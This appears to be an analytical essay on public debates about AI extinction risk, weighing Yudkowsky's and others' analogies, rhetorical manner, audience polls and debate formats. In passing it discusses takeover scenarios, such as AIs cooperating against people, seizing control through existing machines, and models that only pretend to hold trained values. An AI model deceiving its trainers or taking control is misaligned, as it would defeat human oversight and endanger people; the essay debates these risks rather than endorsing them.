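Yudkowsky told Hotz that no number of moons and planets could beat a sun, meaning that people and their helpful AIs together could not match the strongest AIs. Taken literally, the analogy undermines his point, because about 333,000 Earths would have as much mass as the Sun.

His real claim is that intelligence doesn't add up in this way. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, and everyone can recognise the answer. A thousand people working separately have a 63 percent chance that at least one will solve it, and ten thousand are almost certain to succeed. But if the problem is too complicated for any of them to hold in mind, and they can't divide it into parts, ten thousand people have no more chance than one. Stockfish's games against humans are evidence that such problems exist. It is unclear how many problems in a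 struggle for power would be like that, since some, such as defending a power station, divide into parts quite well.

The analogy also leaves out whether the suns would act together. Yudkowsky thought they would, for reasons that came from game theory rather than astronomy.

The lottery ticket analogy, which Yudkowsky used with Patel, is also a reply to the claim that the future is too uncertain for anyone to be confident of doom. It explains well a point that people often miss, which is that a player can be very confident of losing without being able to predict the winning number. One listener in the discussion *Eliezer on the Lunar Society Podcast* (the former name of Patel's show) particularly liked the idea that someone without a detailed model has to choose which set of possibilities to treat as equally likely.

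That decision can determine the answer. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two centimetres, someone who knows nothing else might want the probability that the next cube's side is shorter than one centimetre. The probability is one half if she spreads her uncertainty evenly over lengths, but one eighth if she spreads it evenly over volumes, which go up to eight cubic centimetres. Likewise, people will expect doom if they spread their uncertainty over every goal an AI could possibly have, but not if they spread it over the goals of the people who wrote the training data.

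A person can also be unsure which of these is right. Suppose she gives a 10 percent chance to training reliably producing an AI that cares about people, and otherwise thinks survival is a one-in-a-million lottery:

P(survival) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.1

Adding another billion losing tickets would hardly change the result. To be nearly certain of doom, she would need a strong reason to rule out the 10 percent, and the lottery analogy doesn't provide one.

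### Would plain arguments be better?

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the essay that called the doom case unfalsifiable, objected in 2024 to most of the AI risk analogies he had seen. He accepted analogies as a way to explain a new idea or convey a picture, but thought people kept mistaking them for arguments. In his view, an analogy can support a forecast only as one example from a class of similar cases, and an honest forecaster then has to look for all the relevant cases, not just the frightening ones.

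Barnett's best example was a comparison that Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, had repeated from an art podcast. It likened training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that is charming when young but might tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He questioned the comparison to evolution in the same way, since proponents could have compared AI training to how a person learns during life. He also noticed that they readily found fault with comparisons they disliked, such as the one between AI and Google Maps.

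Barnett offered his own picture, in which AIs grow up inside human society, share our concepts and fill jobs that people designed for them. He called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One commenter replied that choosing which trends to extend also depends on intuition, so Barnett was still reasoning by analogy, only less directly. Another suggested that anyone who uses an analogy should compare it with a plausible rival and explain why theirs fits better. That seems the most useful advice in the exchange. Comparing the retriever with the chimpanzee shows the listener that the argument is about what makes a tame animal safe, and whether AI developers can do what dog breeders did. The breeders had thousands of years, went through many failures, and were always cleverer than the dogs.

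*Too Many Metaphors* makes a more practical complaint, that metaphors obscured most of Yudkowsky's four-hour discussion with Wolfram. The original title said that Yudkowsky was not doing alignment justice. The writer thought he should have kept to orthogonality and instrumental convergence, the two ideas that had convinced the writer. Members of the writer's project group had cited the settlers and the nanobots as reasons to dismiss the whole subject. A commenter disagreed, having found those ideas hard to grasp without the metaphors and parables. The writer also used an analogy, comparing Yudkowsky's style to teaching Sunday-school Christianity to adults.

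Plain language can mislead people as easily as an analogy about chimpanzees if it uses a technical term inaccurately. The post summed up the danger by saying that current "utility functions" don't treat humans as morally valuable, and a commenter pointed out that current AIs have no utility functions in the technical sense.

The evolution analogy caused trouble again in October 2025, when Yudkowsky appeared on the political journalist Ezra Klein's podcast. Some LessWrong readers who shared his worries thought he had lost the audience. One found the analogy persuasive but said that most people rarely think about evolution, so they don't feel its force and proponents need something else. Another said that Yudkowsky kept answering Klein's questions with analogies that had no obvious connection to them. An analogy only works if the listener already understands the thing used as the comparison.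 Evolution had suited an audience of programmers and science readers much better.

### Children, landmines and parrots

Skeptics have favourite analogies too. When Yudkowsky compared a language model to an actress, Patel suggested comparing it to a child instead, arguing that parents who tell a child to be nice usually get a nice person, not someone who acts nice for 20 years. Yudkowsky answered that his parents had raised him as an Orthodox Jew, and he had learned to comply and give the expected answers without believing them. Patel said that most people keep their parents' religion. Yudkowsky replied that the religions around today are the ones that suit human minds, and that a religion designed by aliens would lose far more of its followers.

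The child shows that training can produce real values, and Yudkowsky's childhood shows that it can produce a pretence, but neither shows which is more common in AI. Patel's figures on religion are about human children, who are born with a human brain and a need for their parents' affection, so the comparison with AI has the same fault that he and Pope found with the evolution analogy. Learning during life is still closer to AI training than natural selection is.

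Pope made up an analogy to show what was wrong with the argument from evolution. A carmaker called EVO-Inc. builds cars that sometimes explode. Other carmakers investigate and find that insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps, so its explosions give them no reason to worry about their own cars. The story explains well why a failure is a warning only to people who might repeat its cause. But a landmine on a wheel is easy to see, while nobody can yet determine a large network's goals by looking inside it. By making the cause so obvious, Pope assumed that researchers understand evolution's failure well enough to know they have avoided its cause.

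The skeptics' best-known metaphor is the "stochastic parrot", which the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced in 2021. They meant that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) accepts this as a literal description of the aim of training, but not of what the resulting model can do. The proponents' analogy with evolution does help them here. Selection favoured only reproduction, yet it produced humans, who can prove theorems. That one example is enough to show that training a system on a narrow task can give it much broader abilities.

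## Did the proponents' manner of arguing persuade people or put them off?

Some of the sharpest criticism of how Yudkowsky and Leahy argued came from people who shared their fears. Listeners complained that the two relied on unexplained ideas, wandered off the point, and showed contempt for people who disagreed. Others thought they claimed more certainty than their arguments supported, or told stories so strange that the rest of their case became harder to believe. A speaker can have one of these faults without the others.

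### Jargon and detours

Many of Fridman's viewers had never heard the argument for doom, but several LessWrong members thought Yudkowsky spoke as if the audience already knew it. One said he never properly explained instrumental convergence. Without that explanation, a newcomer may suppose that an AI would need an unusual extra motive to come into conflict with people.

He instead spent a long time on the thought experiment in which Fridman sits in a box inside a civilisation of slow-thinking aliens. Fridman struggled with it, and one listener found the exchange painful. Others suggested giving Fridman a few answers to choose from, or dealing quickly with his digressions before returning to the main point. One admitted to having the same trouble, getting frustrated when people don't understand and probably boring them, because they don't yet see why they should make the effort.

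Two newcomers to the forum questioned the box comparison. One asked why a mind with no fixed lifespan would be impatient with slower beings. The other thought the aliens skewed the comparison, because an AI trained on human writing would be more like a fast human in a world of slow humans. This second point is close to Pope's objection, and Yudkowsky might have answered it sooner with a plainer example. But both newcomers were interested enough to join the forum and write, so the interview hadn't put them off.

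Patel knew the subject well, but some of Yudkowsky's answers were still hard to follow. When Patel asked why an AI's drives would be incompatible with human survival, Yudkowsky talked about splintering a loss function and turning up the intelligence until "some kind of strange coherence is born". A loss function measures the errors that training tries to reduce. He meant that an AI may come to want things that merely went along with low error during training, but a newcomer would have had to work that out alone.

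At the end of the four-hour conversation, Patel asked how a young person could work out what to do about the problem. Yudkowsky's answer took about six minutes. His main advice was to learn how to tell good research from bad, but he also talked about perpetual-motion machines, a change of mind among evolutionary biologists, the students of Nobel laureates and his own Harry Potter novel. He then said he couldn't solve the problem with a sentence in a podcast.

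Some listeners were not put off by Yudkowsky's manner. The person who shared the Patel interview on the Effective Altruism Forum called it the most accessible in-depth introduction to his thinking so far, and had learned his views faster from it than from his essays. They also thought Yudkowsky needed help with public relations, because the public and policymakers have different norms and background knowledge from his usual readers. A listener to the Fridman interview thought his emotional force was already very good, but similarly advised him to work on assuming less.

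### Contempt for the other side

Patel suggested that training might favour a model that really is nice over one that pretends, because pretending takes extra machinery. Yudkowsky called this a "cope", slang for a comforting excuse, before giving his reasons. Those reasons were worth hearing, but with the insult he was also guessing at why Patel believed this, which he had no way of knowing.

He did something similar with Fridman, calling people "kind of whack" if they say that general intelligence is fifty years away. Again he had a decent argument, that nobody could know such a thing even if it were true. But someone who held that view would probably have remembered the insult better than the argument. A forum commenter didn't mind the pessimism in his posts, but thought they insulted their readers and that an editor should cut the insulting parts.

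Leahy's manner itself started a dispute. In a LessWrong discussion of his debate with Verdon, one commenter disliked his "culture war-esque public persona" and doubted it would do any good. The commenter recalled that fairly minor faults in Yudkowsky's manner in the 2000s had led about a dozen people to spend far too much time hating him. Hardly anyone online attacks Nick Bostrom, who makes many of the same arguments.

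Another commenter brought up *Don't Look Up*, a film in which a scientist who has discovered a comet loses her temper on television and helps doom the planet. The commenter concluded that only the calmest and most polished people should speak for the cause. Someone else objected that the film is fiction and asked for real cases.

The few examples from this period's debates don't settle whether the proponents' manner persuaded people or put them off. Leahy shouted at Verdon for having no plan, and Verdon still wouldn't name a time for regulation, though under pressure he accepted that some technologies might have to be banned. Leahy was far more relaxed with Hotz and praised one of his distinctions, and Hotz withdrew an objection about power-seeking. It is hard to credit the gentler tone for this, because Hotz had agreed with Leahy about a great deal from the start.

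A third commenter worried less about Leahy than about a feud between the two camps, which was growing mainly on Twitter. The commenter proposed that well-known members of the safety community correct bad arguments from their own side as publicly as they correct their opponents'. This might impress people outside their circle because it would hurt their standing with their friends.

### More certainty than the argument supports

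When Yudkowsky told Patel that training on human text still left the chance of a good outcome near zero, Patel protested that there is a difference between being wary and saying there is no hope. He suggested that an AI that wants to predict humans might keep some around as a source of data. Yudkowsky replied that once such a story runs to more than about five words, the added details reduce its probability to basically zero.

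Adding details to a story makes it less likely, but survival doesn't depend on any particular story. If there were a hundred ways for humanity to survive, each with a one in a thousand chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance would be 10 percent. Yudkowsky himself uses this reasoning when he says that doom doesn't depend on the particular route he describes.

His confidence also made him easy to criticize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the case for doom lacked evidence that anyone could check. When someone reposted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who accept only one kind of evidence, and linked to his early writing. Yudkowsky may well have done so, but pointing this out is unlikely to persuade a reader who has just complained about missing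 evidence.

### Scenarios that cost credibility

Skeptics most enjoy attacking Yudkowsky's scenario in which microscopic machines kill everyone in the same second, though such machines may be possible. Yudkowsky had told Hotz that his argument didn't need them, but the next day Hotz was still writing about how hard it would be to "one-shot" diamond nanobots. The beginner who wrote about Yudkowsky's metaphors knew people in a project group who cited the nanobots as a reason to dismiss the whole subject.

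Doom proponents can't easily avoid arguments about how an AI could kill everyone, because they sound evasive if they won't describe a method, and describing one invites an argument about it. Yudkowsky has tried leaving out details that people find hard to believe. But when he told Hotz that he had stopped bringing up AIs that rewrite their own code for this reason, Hotz took it as a retreat from "foom", the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself to superhuman intelligence.

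Leaving out an unnecessary argument isn't dishonest, but a duller scenario would probably have served him better than either choice. Shapira tried one on Lumpenspace, arguing that an AI could take control with the internet and machines that already exist. An engineer can dispute that too, but without first having to imagine billions of invisible robots.

### The case for being blunt

The Bankless hosts abandoned their agenda because of what Yudkowsky told them. If a guest had called AI an important policy challenge with some tail risks, they could have moved on to the next question. The hosts' shock probably did more to spread the interview than any single argument in it, although nobody has measured this. Listeners soon posted transcripts for others to discuss.

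His article in *Time* a month later was even blunter, and a reporter soon raised the subject at a White House press briefing. The attention doesn't show that people agreed with him, but he had expected governments to ignore him.

Bluntness can also show that a speaker is sincere. One listener to the Fridman interview, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about a lot, thought he was sincere, even selfless, because he would look foolish if he was wrong and get no credit if he was right, since everyone would be dead. Another replied that Yudkowsky's view was already bringing him more influence than a mainstream opinion would have, and that nobody could prove him wrong in his lifetime. Both listeners thought he was sincere, but the second was right that his incentives weren't as pure as the first supposed.

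Another listener was struck by an anecdote Yudkowsky told about Microsoft's Bing chatbot and a poisoned child. The listener would normally have dismissed the story as too unlikely, but didn't think Yudkowsky would repeat it unless there was some chance it was true. So his manner had earned this listener's trust, or at least hadn't damaged it.

A calmer tone might also mislead people about what he believes. In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Shapira debated the *Time* article with John Alioto, an AI engineer who considered its language violent rhetoric. They discussed whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of mentioning airstrikes. Shapira answered that every enforced treaty ultimately rests on force, and that threatening a country that breaks one is different from encouraging private violence.

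The phrase "strong deterrent" would have upset fewer people, but it would also have hidden the most controversial part of the proposal, which readers needed to know before deciding whether to support it. Alioto had a better case when he asked for more detail about allies, civilians and consequences, which Yudkowsky could have added without softening anything.

Shapira doesn't mind being accused of scaring people. He told the hosts of another podcast that "fearmongering gets a bad rap" and that a fearmonger's job is to deliver fear. That is reasonable if the danger is as large as he thinks, but to someone who doubts it, the remark will sound like an admission that the accusation is true.

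### The book and its reviewers

In speech, people lose their thread and say things they would later cut. When Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), he had a co-author, Nate Soares, as well as editors and time to revise. If the complaints were only about how he performs in conversation, readers should not have had the same complaints about the book.

The proponents' manner of arguing did not persuade several reviewers of their book. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker called it "tendentious and rambling, simultaneously condescending and shallow", and said that the authors hadn't made an evidence-based scientific case. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. The reviewer in *Asterisk*, a magazine with many readers in the authors' circles, described herself as a rationalist and still found the book much less coherent than their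 earlier work.

Other readers had nearly the opposite reaction. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, called the book clearly written, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it sober. Publishers choose such endorsements, so they are weak evidence of what the average reader thought. But independently of the publisher, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* both put the book on their lists of the best of 2025.

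Becker already rejected the argument, so it's hard to tell how much of his irritation came from the prose. Whether readers find a confident tone arrogant or brave probably depends on whether they already think the conclusion is absurd or true. The *Asterisk* review is better evidence about style, because its writer was familiar with the ideas and knew Yudkowsky and Soares's best writing.

The same problem affects judgments of Yudkowsky's interview with Ezra Klein that October. Some LessWrong readers feared that his comparisons to evolution had lost Klein's audience, but these readers already agreed with him and were guessing how strangers felt.

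The book did reach people far outside those circles. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, report that it was an instant bestseller (So8res is Soares's username). They list admirers from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and mention that Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. They naturally chose flattering examples, but the argument evidently appealed to more than programmers.

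A critic with no reason to flatter Yudkowsky makes a similar point more convincingly. In *yudkowsky is not a serious researcher*, the blogger defenderofthebasic credits him with persuading Senator Bernie Sanders and calls it an impressive win. The blogger's less flattering explanation is that Sanders can't see inside the AI industry, so he has to support whichever side seems to be doing good.

### A debate for $10,000

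In the spring of 2026, an anonymous Twitter user known as 47F, who described himself as the director of an AI laboratory, challenged Yudkowsky to a debate. According to Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, 47F put $10,000 in escrow, which Yudkowsky would receive just for turning up. Shapira didn't think Yudkowsky needed the money, and understood the fee as a way for challengers to prove they were serious. Shapira agreed to host the debate on his personal YouTube channel rather than on Doom Debates.

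Yudkowsky and 47F recorded their debate in early May. 47F opened by saying he forfeited, but continued for most of an hour. He argued that Yudkowsky's rhetoric could get AI researchers killed and asked him to disown violence, which Yudkowsky did several times. 47F also said that Yudkowsky didn't understand language models, and that nobody can predict the future well enough to be so certain. Yudkowsky answered the last point with his lottery comparison.

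47F did catch Yudkowsky in a mistake, which Yudkowsky admitted. He had described transformers as merely matrix multiplications, which leaves out other operations they need. But 47F seldom developed an argument. He told viewers to ask "your clanker", slang for an AI system. He also interrupted, yelled and swore, though Yudkowsky interrupted too.

Yudkowsky answered the best question of the evening poorly. 47F asked whether Yudkowsky's own work could cause AI to kill everyone, and he said he didn't see this as a significant possibility. Altman had written in 2023 that Yudkowsky got many people interested in building general AI and helped DeepMind find funding. Yudkowsky could have argued that others would have built it anyway, or that his warnings had done more good than harm. Instead, he dismissed the possibility outright, which made him look as overconfident as his critics say he is.

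One reader of defenderofthebasic thought 47F had never wanted a debate. The reader wrote that, by 47F's own account, 47F hoped the payment would let him restrict what Yudkowsky said about AI on grounds of "trade libel" (false statements that damage a business). The terms Shapira described contained no such restriction. The reader, who had listened only to the audio, thought 47F was the unserious one.

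Viewers of the video also saw Yudkowsky in a steampunk costume with a hat and goggles. In *Please Be Serious*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a member who believes AI could cause extinction called the debate a farce and the decision to accept it a mistake. The writer argued that well-known people choose their opponents carefully to protect their reputations. Yudkowsky has no degree to impress strangers with and, in the writer's view, little charisma. The post ends by asking him to keep writing but stop appearing in public, and in the comments the writer suggested Soares as a better speaker.

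The replies were mostly unsympathetic. One commenter said that founding a well-known nonprofit and writing a famous book are rarer credentials than a degree, and offered to bet that Yudkowsky would rank in the top tenth of the population as a speaker. Another compared him to Richard Stallman, the eccentric founder of the free software movement, who attracted unusual people while others in ordinary suits spoke to companies. A third thought it was sad to deny a tired man fun clothes at an unimportant event. A fourth suspected that people are fed up with polished professionals.

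The Stallman comparison is the most useful of these because it depends on the movement also having people in suits, as free software did. If most newcomers meet the argument for doom through Yudkowsky, they will associate the movement with his costume, whatever the next speaker wears. But the writer's remedy is too drastic for the evidence. One bad debate with an abusive stranger is a reason to avoid such opponents, not to give up interviews like the one with Patel. Even a defender of Yudkowsky agreed that he should probably avoid anonymous opponents, though Yudkowsky himself wanted a second round, according to the notes for Shapira's discussion of the debate four days later.

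### What anyone has measured

*Please Be Serious* cites one figure, from a poll on a Reddit forum for followers of the podcaster Sam Harris. The poll asked whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, and 300 of 571 respondents, or 53 percent, said no. A defender of Yudkowsky thought that getting nearly half to take such an alarming claim seriously was an achievement. The writer replied that the poll hadn't asked whether people agreed with Yudkowsky, and that it's possible to take someone seriously and still think he is wrong.

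The writer is right about the question, but the poll is weak evidence either way. Its respondents chose to answer, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, enough to include an even split. The poll also didn't ask whether they objected to his manner, his conclusion or something they had read about him.

The $10,000 debate reached few people. It had about 17,000 views when one commenter checked, which suggests that it did little harm or good. By comparison, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares vested, because he feared that AI would kill everyone. Within a day, more than 100 million people had read his post about the resignation, according to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026).

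Coxon made much the same claim as Yudkowsky, but he had worked on the technology and gave up money to say it, which may signal sincerity better than blunt language does. He still drew suspicion. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who opposes the doomers, grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt but says Coxon had it before he joined the industry, and that a well-organised network helped him publicise his exit.

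Experiments can show how a message affects people who didn't choose to hear it. In three experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't test the effect of a speaker's tone, appearance or hours of argument, so they don't show whether the proponents' manner persuaded people or put them off.

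Hardly any of the measured evidence concerns these speakers, and none of the figures above separates the effect of Yudkowsky's manner from that of his message. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by recording the same argument twice, once with the jargon and insults and once without, showing each version to a random half of the participants, and questioning them again a month later. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 45 percent in the share who take the danger seriously.

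## Do hours-long conversations clarify more than timed staged debates?

An event can change people's minds without helping them understand the other side. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University, then answered common objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 listeners' answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Of the 15 listeners who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

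These listeners had chosen to hear a talk about AI killing everyone, and Soares measured the effect of his own speech. They also left more confident in their answers, but nobody asked them to explain why a skeptic would disagree.

A debate makes a disagreement clearer when the speakers agree on what their main terms mean and on the crux, so that listeners know what would settle the matter. It also helps if speakers answer questions before anyone changes the subject. Whether a speaker says they have changed their mind matters least, since two people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

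### A staged debate in Toronto

The best-known staged debate of the period took place in a 90-minute slot at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023, according to Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The motion was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

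According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and a short time for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Von Wendt agreed with the motion and thought the moderator ran the debate fairly.

The open discussion lasted forty minutes, an average of ten for each of the four pairs of opponents. That was not long, especially since LeCun and Mitchell, who were on the same side, disagreed with each other. LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive fairly soon and that developers would keep it under control, while Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. Bengio and Tegmark therefore needed one argument about safety for LeCun and another about progress for Mitchell.

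Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the opponents of the motion. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The video gave the result as 61 to 39, but the organisers later corrected it to 64 to 36.

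Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a three-point swing doesn't show that. The swing would have been the same if 20 percent had moved one way and 17 percent the other. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares could match each person's two answers. They found that 39 percent of the listeners changed theirs, although the share who put the risk at 40 percent or higher rose by only eight points.

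Nobody has said how many people replied to the email in Toronto. If a random sample of 400 audience members had replied, the margin of error would have been almost five points. So the vote doesn't show which side was more persuasive, and it wasn't designed to measure whether anyone understood the disagreement better.

There is some evidence that even attentive listeners misunderstood the staged debate. Von Wendt, who was on Bengio's side, first wrote in his summary that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent, one of the most important numbers in the debate. Bengio wrote in the comments that this figure was for superhuman AI, and that he had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

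Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also agreed with the motion, described five ways the speakers had talked past each other. One was over whether to count people's efforts to prevent the danger when judging the risk. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in cities. An outsider can say that fires seldom spread through a modern city, but the fire chief has to take the possibility extremely seriously, because the fire department's work is what stops them from spreading.

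The speakers also kept arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes pointed out that nobody would hesitate to call a giant meteor an existential threat if astronomers expected it to hit the Earth in 2123. He was especially frustrated with Bengio for nearly conceding that the danger had to be less than 20 years away to matter.

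Byrnes also complained that the speakers slipped into arguing about what governments should do. His own views show that this is a separate question from how dangerous AI is, since he thought the danger was very serious but mildly opposed a ban on large training runs. He also objected when Mitchell said that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms such as bias. That argument only works if the motion is false, because a 10 percent chance of extinction within 50 years would deserve attention whatever else was going wrong. Finally, he complained that both sides chose words for the impression they would make, which he thought was a bad way to find the truth, though a good way to win a debate.

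Byrnes then suggested two real cruxes. LeCun believed he knew roughly how to build an obedient human-level AI, but Byrnes thought LeCun's design would produce one that pursued its own interests. He would have asked Mitchell how anyone could be 99 percent sure that human-level AI was more than 30 years away. Both would have been better topics than the motion because they are specific points on which the speakers disagreed.

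### The long debates on the same measures

Some of the long podcast debates were moderated, though listeners sometimes describe them as unmoderated. Scarfe timed the opening statements of Hotz and Leahy, and Patel introduced himself as the moderator of the Hotz–Yudkowsky livestream, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. The two longest recordings, with Verdon and Wolfram, were much closer to open conversations.

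They also differed greatly in length. Hotz's two debates took about 90 minutes each, the same as the slot for the Munk Debate in Toronto. But Hotz faced one opponent at a time, so each speaker had about 45 minutes, compared with roughly 20 at the Munk Debate. Wolfram and Yudkowsky had about 130 minutes each.

The ratings in this table are the author's own reading, and another listener could reasonably change several of them.

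| Debate | Agreed definitions | Crux both accept | Questions answered | Stated change of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munk Debate, about 90 min | No: "existential threat" had no agreed time limit or conditions | No | Few; the subject kept changing | None from the speakers |
| Hotz–Leahy, about 90 min | Partly: they separated loyalty to the owner from resistance to tricks | Partly: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders | Most | Yes: Hotz dropped an objection about power-seeking |
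| Hotz–Yudkowsky, about 90 min | No: they disputed what they had agreed about foom | No: Hotz named one near the end | Some | None on the main question |
| Leahy–Verdon, 3 h | No: the goal of growth stayed vague | No | Some; Verdon never said when to regulate | Partly: Verdon accepted that some bans might be necessary |
| Wolfram–Yudkowsky, 4 h 19 min | Partly: "steering" replaced "wanting" | Partly: whether accidental goals are usually lethal | More in the later hours | Partly: Wolfram accepted that accidental goals are likely |

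The long debates clarified somewhat more than the Munk Debate, but the longest was not the clearest. Hotz's 90-minute debate with Leahy was the clearest, and it was the only long one with timed openings. Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky was less clear, though it took place the same month and lasted about as long, so neither length nor Hotz's participation alone explains the difference.

The style of questioning may explain the difference in clarity better than length does. Leahy asked Hotz about one hypothetical after another until Hotz gave a direct answer, even an embarrassing one. It helped that Hotz was willing to follow his principles wherever they led, which many guests are not. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz chose most of the topics but tended to leave them early.

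Even with Leahy, the conversation moved quickly. According to the chapter list for MLST's *George Hotz and Connor Leahy on AI Safety*, he and Hotz covered six topics in less than 14 minutes, from whether others could exploit an aligned AI to a limit on computing power. They then spent almost 12 minutes on what having a powerful AI would be like, during which Hotz had to explain what he would do with one.

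Five debates among nine people are too few to show that one format is better. Only one debate in the table was staged, and its motion was unusually vague. The pairs also differed in how much they agreed on beforehand. Hotz accepted most of Leahy's premises, whereas Mitchell accepted hardly any of Bengio's. The audiences chose what to watch, and people who publish notes on a four-hour conversation are probably more patient than those who stopped watching after 20 minutes.

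A fairer test would have the same pairs of speakers debate similar questions in both formats. Listeners would then write down each speaker's position and what would change that speaker's mind, and the speakers would grade the answers. This would measure understanding directly and show whether the speakers saw the same point as central to their disagreement.

### Is the extra time worth it?

Daniel Miessler enjoyed the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate but thought that 90 percent of it was heat and not light. In Miessler's view, debates like this one never isolate the disagreements. He suggested a procedure for doing so:

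1. Find a disagreement.
2. Have each speaker state their position on it.
3. Listen to a rebuttal.
4. Decide whether that has resolved it.
5. Go round again if it hasn't, or move on to the next disagreement.

He complained that speakers instead produce 39 versions of the second step and never reach the fourth. It reminded him of an old martial arts film where the fighters make elaborate movements but never simply hit each other. He wanted people to keep the points and counterpoints in a public GitHub repository.

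A written record would have helped Hotz and Yudkowsky, who kept disputing what they had already agreed on. But Miessler's first step is harder than he suggests. His list of disagreements starts with whether people have time to prepare, yet he says the date hardly matters to Yudkowsky's argument. Speakers who followed the list would begin with a crux for only one of them. To avoid this, they would first have to ask each other whether being convinced on a point would change their conclusion.

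The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the first half of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hotz went quite well. He said such discussions often wander among 10 to 20 metaphors and talking points, which are worth hearing once but not over and over. Yudkowsky has standard answers to common objections, and Hotz would raise a variation of one, hear the answer and move on, even when the answer was not fully convincing and he could have pressed harder. Mowshowitz thought a good conversation with Yudkowsky had to get past those answers or start somewhere new.

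More time would not have solved this, because Hotz could have used another hour to raise more objections. But he named cooperation between AIs as the crux with only about six minutes left, and he had had no chance to prepare for it. A second debate a week later that started with the crux might have achieved more than doubling the length of the first.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky had enough time to recover from a slow start. New Savanna's blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) is the best evidence for the long format. It describes them as coming to understand each other by the fourth hour. The blogger had expected them to talk past each other for much longer, and was impressed by how hard they worked to understand each other whenever it happened. A debate with a 90-minute limit would have ended just after their discussion of how an AI perceives the laws of physics, long before they reached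 accidental goals.

The same author still hesitated to recommend the whole recording and thought that someone could write up the parts on computation and AI risk in about 2,000 words. If the two men spoke at 150 words a minute, they said about 39,000 words, so the write-up would be roughly 5 percent as long as the conversation. Wolfram may have needed hours to work out what Yudkowsky meant, but not everyone who wants to know what he learned needs to listen to all of it.

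Long recordings can also leave basic terms undefined. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break the arguments of Lex Fridman's guests into premises. Of the 1,943 conclusions they collected about the effects of AI, 76 percent depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. The models inferred these missing premises, and two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. About 40 percent of the definitions the arguments needed were unstated, even though guests on Fridman's show can talk for hours. An opponent might have asked for these definitions, but Leahy and Verdon talked for three hours without agreeing on what growth was for.

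The same analysis suggests that the argument over extinction isn't mainly a misunderstanding about words. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and found that the two contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs on existential risk, compared with 37 percent on jobs. The two sides disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, but seldom about present facts.

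For example, the researchers compared LeCun's interview with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both men thought extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about the current state of AI, but they differed over how quickly its abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The comparison gives a clearer account of LeCun's disagreement with the proponents than most listeners could have taken from the Toronto debate, and it didn't require the two men to meet. But if they did meet, either might reject a premise that a model had supplied for him.

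### Eight weeks with moderators

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, tried a much more thorough approach by organising an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

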